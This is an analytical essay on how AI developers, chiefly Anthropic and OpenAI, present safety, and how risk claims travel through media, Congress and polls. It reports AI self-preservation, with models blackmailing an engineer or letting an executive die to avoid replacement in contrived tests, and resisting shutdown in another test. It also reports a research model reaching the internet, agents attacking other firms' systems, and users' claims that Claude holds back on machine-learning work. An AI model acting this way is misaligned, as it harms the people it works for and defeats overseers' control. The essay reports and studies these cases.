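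Critics disagreed about what Anthropic had lost. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought the policy had always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected harm from existing products. Criminals had used Claude for fraud and, according to security researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had a nearly opposite worry, telling TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that raised an alarm.

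*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defends the change with reservations. It argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment on paper that it won't follow, and that the result will depend on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react. This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in 2026 but a poor defence of the original promise, because it implies that readers should never have relied on that promise.

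Anthropic's log of changes shows what replaced the promise. In April Anthropic reported that it had achieved two goals from its roadmap. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the same projects. The other was to complete an internal report on whether different rules for retaining data could improve its safeguards. This work may be useful, but a company that sets its own goals and announces when it has met them is unlikely to miss many of them. Later that month Anthropic made a more substantial change, giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

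Anthropic's conditional promise to delay may now matter more than it expected. In February 2026 the company could plausibly say that others were ahead. By September outsiders were describing it as the leader, and Amodei was warning that AI agents could cause a disaster within a year. Both conditions for a delay looked close to being met, but Anthropic announced no delay of its own and instead asked the whole industry to slow down together. This didn't break the promise, because Anthropic's leaders decide whether the conditions are met.

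### OpenAI stops training, twice

For more than two years, Anthropic promised to pause if necessary, but it never announced a pause. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. On 20 September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says this second pause lasted until 1 October.

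The pauses were expensive. If a company spends $30 billion a year on computing power for research, eleven idle days cost about $900 million. OpenAI's actual cost was surely lower, because it could use many of the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It also lost time to its rivals, which is harder to measure in dollars.

A sympathetic observer would say that OpenAI put safety before speed when no law required it to. The company also now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These are lasting expenses, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have stopped at the pause.

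On a less generous reading, OpenAI paused to fix a fault that could have hurt the company. Its agents had already attacked other companies' systems that summer, and another such incident could have brought lawsuits and much stricter laws. An insincere developer would have paused too, so in terms of costly signalling, the pause is weak evidence of motive. It also made public that OpenAI had a model able to escape its enclosure, which Serazio would recognise as both alarm and advertising.

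The second reading explains the timing better, since OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't fix the fault with less publicity. Under either reading, the pauses are useful evidence against developers' common claim that nobody can stop alone in a race. OpenAI stopped alone for eleven days and remained one of the leading developers. Eleven days is far from a year, but a short pause evidently depends on whether a company's leaders are willing to make one.

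### Models held back

Anthropic has delayed or restricted several products. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and later said it had not wanted to speed up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained about 100 million users in two months. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, and it has trailed ChatGPT among consumers ever since.

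This is the hardest of Anthropic's delays to dismiss as advertising, because the company said almost nothing in public about the model while holding it back. But Anthropic knowingly sacrificed less than it seems in hindsight, because nobody in 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would be. ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI too.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos much more publicly in April 2026. It said that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in software, and gave it first to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Altman called this fear-based marketing. He had a point about the effect, since the announcement made the model sound very powerful. Large companies also paid to use it, so Anthropic still earned some income from the model.

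But the claim behind the restriction was unusually easy to check. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, its maintainers can confirm the flaw and publish a fix. Anthropic's examples included one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A company can exaggerate the importance of such flaws, but it can't make them up. It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by limiting access. If it lacked the computing power to offer so large a model to everyone, it would have had to limit access anyway.

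A more recent restriction angered customers. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the software developer Pietro Schirano, who complains that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when he uses them for machine learning research. He built a tool that sends such work to OpenAI's or Google's models. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but that it had "limited some AI research skills in training" with Claude Fable 5.2. He gave the example of work on kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips.

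Anthropic gives up business by making Claude worse at something customers want, and doing so fits its stated fear of AI that improves itself. The limits also brought bad publicity, since Schirano took his work to competitors and publicly explained why. A sceptic would point out that many of the people who do machine learning research with Claude build models that compete with Anthropic's, so the limits hold back its rivals as well as a dangerous process.

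Knowing whether Anthropic's own researchers work under the same limits would help to separate these explanations. If they use a version without the limits, the company is slowing down everyone else but not itself. Schirano's complaint also needs some caution, because a model that makes ordinary mistakes in difficult research looks much like one that is holding back, and a user who knows about the limits will tend to blame the limits.

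Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that precaution can put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its restricted releases suggest that this disadvantage varies widely. Anthropic probably lost a market by holding back Claude in 2022, but holding back Mythos brought it valuable attention.

### When capability passes for safety

A developer can also claim credit for safety work that it would have done without any concern for safety. Critics call this safetywashing, by analogy with the "greenwashing" of polluting products. A developer can do this without saying anything false. For example, it might train a more capable model, find that the model also scores better on something described as a safety test, and report the improvement as progress in safety.

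Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined how easily this could happen in *Safetywashing* (2024). They first gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capability, calculated statistically to best account for its results on many tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then checked how closely the models' results on a range of safety benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, followed that score.

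Scores on many of the tests followed general capability very closely. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, where 1 would be a perfect match. So did a well-known test of moral judgement, although Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the study, had helped create it. Scores on tests of social bias barely followed capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

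Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 for capability, and 44, 54, 64 and 74 on a safety test, always 4 points higher. A developer that announces the rise from 64 to 74 as an advance in safety has told the public only that its new model is more capable. If another model with a capability score of 60 got 72 on the safety test, it would be 8 points above what its capability predicts, and those 8 points would be much better evidence of progress in safety.

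Safety tests whose scores rise with capability can still measure something important. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions about medicine is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues were concerned with where effort and credit should go. Commercial competition will improve anything that comes with capability, so safety funding does more good when researchers spend it on problems that competition won't solve.

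Ren and other members of the same group have since designed a test with this in mind. MASK, published in 2025, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It records what a model states as its belief, then pressures the model to say something else and counts how often it contradicts itself. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. An older test that rewarded correct answers would have rated the larger models as more truthful.

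Anthropic reported that 6% of its research computing power went to safety, a figure that excluded work serving both safety and capability. A company bent on safetywashing would have included that work to report a higher number.

Campaigners now use the term "safety washing" more broadly. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Anthropic of safety washing the development of superintelligence itself. She argues that the company has popularised the premature idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. Because she objects that good safety research makes a reckless project look respectable, her charge would stand even if all of Anthropic's research were excellent, and no benchmark could settle it.

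### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, combines many of these complaints. It says that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

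The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei had signed, also organised this one. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a "rare coalition". They included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates; the computer scientist Judea Pearl; the psychologist Steven Pinker; the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe; and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Watson's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* counted about 430 signatories by the next evening. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) reported more than 1,000 by 24 November.

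People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI signed the statement. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, appears on the same list as Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement for building AI as fast as possible. The wording made it easier for both to sign, because it says that *Anthropic warns* of AI escaping control, and a signatory can accuse the company of hypocrisy without believing the warning. The list is therefore evidence that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but very weak evidence of how dangerous its models are.

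Some signatories also have a stake in the matter. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on openly released models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a nominal salary. Such interests hardly apply to the mathematicians and philosophers on the list, and the charges can be checked against the record regardless of who signed.

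*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers base their case on the pitch to investors about self-improvement, the policy change in February and the lobbying over safety bills. Anthropic did present self-improvement to investors as an advantage, although it described the danger in the same document. It also did weaken its pledges. Saying it did so "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which its chief science officer explained to a national magazine, but describes the missing tests for the fourth safety level quite well. The charge of self-serving lobbying fits the bill that leaked in October, but fits badly with Anthropic's opposition in 2025 to a ban on state AI laws, since the ban would have saved it money.

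The conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is harder to assess, because the statement doesn't name a company that is safe. Anthropic scored highest of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues examined, at 34%, but a company can be more careful than all its rivals and still not be careful enough. The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company and gains money and influence by doing so.

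Anthropic answered its critics in general terms, without mentioning the abandoned promise to pause. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company "has sought to create a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. On the day of the share sale, Daniela Amodei had joked at the Nasdaq that some people called Anthropic weird, and said it differed from other technology companies largely because its culture put safety first.

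The "race to the top" is a claim about what rivals do, so we can test it against their behavior. Rivals copied Anthropic's idea of a safety framework, but since then OpenAI has added an exception to its framework in case a competitor acts recklessly, and Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise because of competitors. Companies can copy a weaker commitment as readily as a stronger one, and the weaker one is easier to keep.

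## How do developers' accounts spread, and whom do they persuade?

Most people hear about AI's dangers in shortened form from a news article, a podcast, a politician or a friend, and few read a developer's safety framework or its S-1. Developers therefore have little control over the version of their statements that reaches most people.

### From the company to the public

| Route | Who pays | Who checks |
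|---|---|---|
| Executives' essays and posts | The developer | Its own staff |
| Interviews and podcasts | The outlet, usually through advertising | The interviewer, and editors if there are any |
| Safety reports | The developer | The developer, and outside testers it invites |
| News about safety reports | Readers and advertisers | Reporters and editors, often within a day |
| Research and fellowships | Philanthropies, governments and developers | Reviewers at journals, though many papers appear before review |
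| Think tanks and industry bodies | Donors or member companies | Their own staff |
| Critics | Readers, employers or investors | Editors, and the people they criticise |

An interviewer can object to a doubtful claim, but hosts and guests have interests too. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted, whom he did not name, had told him Amodei had said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks, one of the hosts, called this "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei responded on X, where he rarely posts, and the secondhand remark became national news when Fortune (2026) reported the exchange. His reply gave reporters a reason to repeat the remark, but listeners might have taken silence for agreement.

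Some findings reach politicians almost directly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had manipulated Claude to automate much of a cyber-espionage campaign. Later that month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cited the report, praised Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the attack, and asked the company to testify. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee had good reason to ask Anthropic, which could see how the attackers had used Claude when outsiders could not, but this also made the company the main source of evidence about its own success.

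The influence of grants and fellowships is harder to trace, because the money often passes through several organisations. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's former philanthropy, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The fellows did not work for Anthropic, but critics pointed to the close personal ties between the philanthropy and the company. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that some of its senior people had come from Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration. He answered that the company had "a simple goal", to win the race and make reliable technology, but did not address her question.

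Accepting a grant does not mean taking instructions from the funder, though. People who already fear AI are the most likely to apply for a fellowship on its risks, so the money may do more to bring them to Washington than to change anyone's mind.

Most American think tanks can keep their donors' names private. House rules require witnesses to disclose government grants, but not companies' gifts to their employers. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum and the head of a security startup among the witnesses at a June hearing. Google helped found the Forum and is a member, so two witnesses who appeared to be separate both had Google's backing.

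Critics also spread developers' claims, as Vinsel's idea of criti-hype suggests. An article that calls a warning a marketing trick has to repeat the warning, and some readers will be hearing it for the first time. But critics also have the strongest motive to look for errors, so without them the public would hear fewer corrections as well as fewer exaggerations.

### How much AI news comes from industry?

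In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford University's Reuters Institute examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Even that comparison may understate the industry's share, because an academic source can also be an industry source. The title of the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* hints at this overlap. Hinton held a university post while he worked for Google, as did LeCun while he worked for Meta.

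The British figures predate ChatGPT, so they can't show the current situation. A later overview, Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, quotes an AI professor who rated media reporting on AI about two out of ten. It concludes that research gives his view some support, but adds that some journalists and outlets are highly respected.

Dependence on companies also varies by outlet. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that technology publications led coverage of products, while business media mostly wrote about finance. The use of AI in elections was the third most important topic in online and traditional general media but barely appeared in the two technology publications.

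A count of sources can miss the industry's influence over what becomes news. If an article about a new model quotes one executive and three critics, a researcher will record it as mostly critical, but the company still chose the subject and the timing. But a journalist can also use a company's facts to criticize it. Anthis and colleagues describe how an entrepreneur might connect AI chips with a new industrial revolution, while a critic might connect them with fear. Stories about catastrophe may also depend on companies less than product stories do, since academics and former employees such as Coxon supply many of the warnings.

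### One blackmail test and its many versions

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report. In one test, Anthropic told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

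Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. It did so more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail someone or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it usually tried ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and wrote that they did not seem to reflect the model's ordinary behaviour.

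"Rare" and "84%" can both accurately describe how often a model resorts to blackmail. Suppose testers run each of 1,000 scenarios 100 times and get blackmail in only one scenario, in 84 of its runs. The rate is 84% in that scenario and less than a tenth of one percent overall. Neither figure shows how often a model in real use would meet such a situation.

The next day's reports varied in how much of this they kept. Nolan (2025) wrote "in a fictional test" in the opening summary of *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned that the emails were fictional and that the model had first tried less drastic steps. It also reported that Apollo Research, an outside group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

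Other headline writers left out the fictional setting. Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, replaced an invented engineer with Claude's creators, although the article explained that the test was fictional. The Decoder wrote that Claude had "blackmailed an engineer" and that under simulated threats it sometimes "started showing a mind of its own". PC Gamer's headline gave the 84% figure without the scenario that produced it. A reader who saw only these headlines could reasonably think that Claude had threatened a real person.

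The verb is part of the trouble. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that active verbs encourage readers to imagine a speaker with intentions, even when ChatGPT only "says" that Paris is the capital of France. "Blackmail" does this much more strongly. But it is hard to find a better word for a message that threatens to expose an affair, so a writer who wants to be accurate has to describe the test as well.

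Anthropic's leaders responded to the finding by reassuring people about the product on sale and warning them about later ones. Jan Leike, who led the company's safety work, told Axios that after fixes "we ended up in a really good spot", but that the results made it more obvious that safety research was "very needed". Amodei said that testing would not be enough once models could threaten humanity, and that current models had not reached that point.

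A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers, along with the code so that outsiders could repeat the tests. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for models from OpenAI and xAI, and 79% for DeepSeek's R1. The problem was evidently not limited to Claude. Opus 4's rate had risen from 84% to 96% in a new experiment, which suggests that the rate depends considerably on the set-up. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

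The claim reached Congress on 25 June 2025, at the hearing where Hinson questioned Clark. According to the transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025), Representative Neal Dunn said he had read about the test in Clark's own newsletter. He stressed that it was an experiment, a point several headline writers had left out. But he was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, called the engineer the "chief engineer", and said the model had ignored "clear instructions to the contrary". He may have confused it with a different test, in which Palisade Research had told OpenAI's models to allow themselves to be shut down. He did not mention that Anthropic had left the model no other way to avoid replacement.

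Dunn asked whether he should be worried. "You shouldn't be worried", Clark replied, because American companies do this research and publish it, and he suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. Later in the hearing, Clark told another member that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you to design its own successor". Clark had used the same finding to calm one congressman and to warn another. The two answers are compatible, but in the second he did not mention that the company was fictional.

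About a year later, the story was still changing. Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board for Google Cloud, as saying that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". But in the original test, Anthropic had given the model the emails.

Sacks told the same programme that the researchers had reworked their prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", and called the study irresponsible. Whatever the true number, he was right that the test was built to produce extreme behaviour, as Anthropic had written in its report. But like a car crash test, a contrived test can be quite good evidence that something can happen, even though it is poor evidence of how often it will.

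Most of the distortion came from people outside Anthropic, some of them hostile to the company, so the episode doesn't look like a campaign that Anthropic directed. But Anthropic did supply a lurid story and a precise percentage, which were easier to remember than the conditions. It also had good reason to publish the result, because if a former employee had revealed it instead, people would have asked what else the company was hiding.

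### What five headlines do to a reader

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether readers believe headlines, which counting headlines can't show. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

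Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential risk, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

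The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group.

| What participants rated | Scale | First result | Result in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
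| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

An increase of 0.28 is about what would result if 28 people in every 100 moved up one point and the rest did not change. The effect is modest, but it came from a few minutes' reading. It was less certain on a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 was not statistically significant after adjustment.

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four false positives on average. The only result that pointed towards distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed significance after adjustment. In the larger third study, the estimate was slightly positive. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate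 harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The study is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs. But it measured reactions to a single short reading, and people who hear such warnings weekly for years might respond differently. Participants could also rate both dangers as serious without choosing between them, while a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose.

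### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out this view, which it calls the Distraction Argument, in two premises. According to one premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
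- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda, Uuk and their co-authors ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

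Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But the authors think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increase in worry, and they point out that money can also pay for work on present problems. Executives were already powerful before anyone discussed extinction.

One paper finds little evidence that companies consistently direct attention to the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

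On the fourth effect, they cite Governor Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. This example is out of date, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later and New York passed the RAISE Act. Politicians evidently now legislate about future dangers, and they still legislate about present ones. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

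The remaining premise is that these effects would amount to distraction. The paper counters that attention is not always a fixed quantity, and cites evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while worry about extinction spread. It concedes some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk.

Their case is strongest against the claim that talk of extinction *causes* the four effects, a claim for which critics have offered little proof. It is weaker as proof that no distraction occurred. If funding for AI ethics rose by 10%, it might have risen by 30% without the competition, and nobody can observe what would have happened. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That gives readers a reason to check the examples, which is easy to do.

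Some defenders of talking about AI disasters say a degree of distraction would be justified. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This argument does not rebut critics who think the probability is practically zero, and it does not establish how much attention to take from harms that are certain.

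The critics' better reply is that distraction works through institutions. Freire and colleagues accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple effect on individuals, but point out that the results don't show what happens to official agendas, research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If an agency with 20 AI specialists on discrimination cases moved eight of them to catastrophic risk, work on discrimination would fall by 40%, even if the public stayed just as worried about it.

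*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar argument about poorer countries. It quotes the view that wealthy parties' focus on existential risk increases investment in the digital economy, with "colonial injustices as collaterals". It also warns that misinformation is already doing damage in places such as Kenya.

Britain offers a partial test of whether concern about existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 the government gave a new AI taskforce £100 million, and the institute that grew out of it concentrated on the most capable models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, so present harms did lose a place on its agenda. But ministers were by then talking less about extinction and more about crime and national security, so concern about existential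 risk is not the obvious cause. Settling the question would require tracking budgets and staff across many agencies and finding out where the money for catastrophic risk came from.

### Can an argument move an expert?

Ordinary readers' views shifted a little after they read five headlines. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested longer texts on people who work in AI. He emailed 1,090 people and got responses from 111, mostly academics. Each rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four texts and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk.

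Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, so the data can't show that the warnings caused it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Field's result therefore rules out large shifts in opinion, but he could easily have missed one as small as Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of participants.

The experts disagreed deeply before they read anything. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others thought it could become an agent that might resist. Safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for industry professionals. Still, 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

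People who knew more AI safety terms tended to worry more. Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity, but people who were already worried could have learned more terms because they had more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study, and they had probably chosen it because they were concerned. A programme like that can spread ideas among its fellows without making those ideas more persuasive to outsiders.

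Experts disagree about which AI risks are most worrying, which may be a sign that developers' warnings have not captured expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to pick the three areas, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the choices had been spread evenly, each area would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice was only about twice as common as chance would make it. The five-year limit may have reduced the number who chose more distant dangers.

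### What frightened legislators ask for

Legislators may matter more than either group, and the June 2025 hearing strongly affected some of them. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, records that the committee's senior Democrat opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

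But Johnson then worried that too much attention to safety would slow the country down. "We have got to win", he said, meaning the race with China. Representative Ritchie Torres wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. A warning that AI will be enormously powerful can persuade listeners to restrain it or to build it first. At a hearing titled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", several members concluded that the country should build it first. Clark encouraged them by saying that Anthropic wanted to win the race and saw no trade-off between safety and speed.

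Fear of powerful AI was one of several concerns in Congress. At a 2026 House roundtable with AI executives and academics, members asked about sexual deepfakes, AI's use in the war with Iran, and its energy consumption, according to the Office of Rep. Min. By August, they could also cite real incidents, rather than a fictional test, to argue that AI was dangerous. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) describes letters to both companies about agents that had misbehaved.

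### What polls can and cannot show

Polls give politicians another reason to act. Mark Beall, who supported federal rules as a witness at the 2025 hearing, cited "clear evidence in the polling" that Americans were concerned. In September 2026, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were still somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought progress was too slow.

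These figures show that many Americans share a fear that developers have voiced, but not that developers caused it. In the same year, Americans heard about rogue agents, worried about their jobs, fought data centres near their homes and saw campaigns on which AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars. Many had also grown up with films about machines that kill people. Public fear may even have influenced developers, if executives talk about danger partly because the public already expects them to take it seriously.

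Suppose concern rose from 60% to 73% overall in a year when developers gave many more warnings, and from 60% to 71% among people who had heard none of them. The warnings might then account for only about two points of the overall rise. Even this comparison could be misleading, because people who miss every warning probably follow less news of any kind.

The wording of a question also affects how people answer. A person who had never thought about extinction may say "somewhat concerned" when a pollster mentions it, and then not think about it again. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated several kinds of harm and consistently thought the immediate ones more likely.

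Their experiments show that reading about extinction can raise concern, so developers' warnings have probably added to public concern. But the experiments varied what people read, not who it came from, so we can't tell whether a developer's name makes a warning more or less persuasive. Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning from a chief executive, from an academic without company ties, or with no named source.
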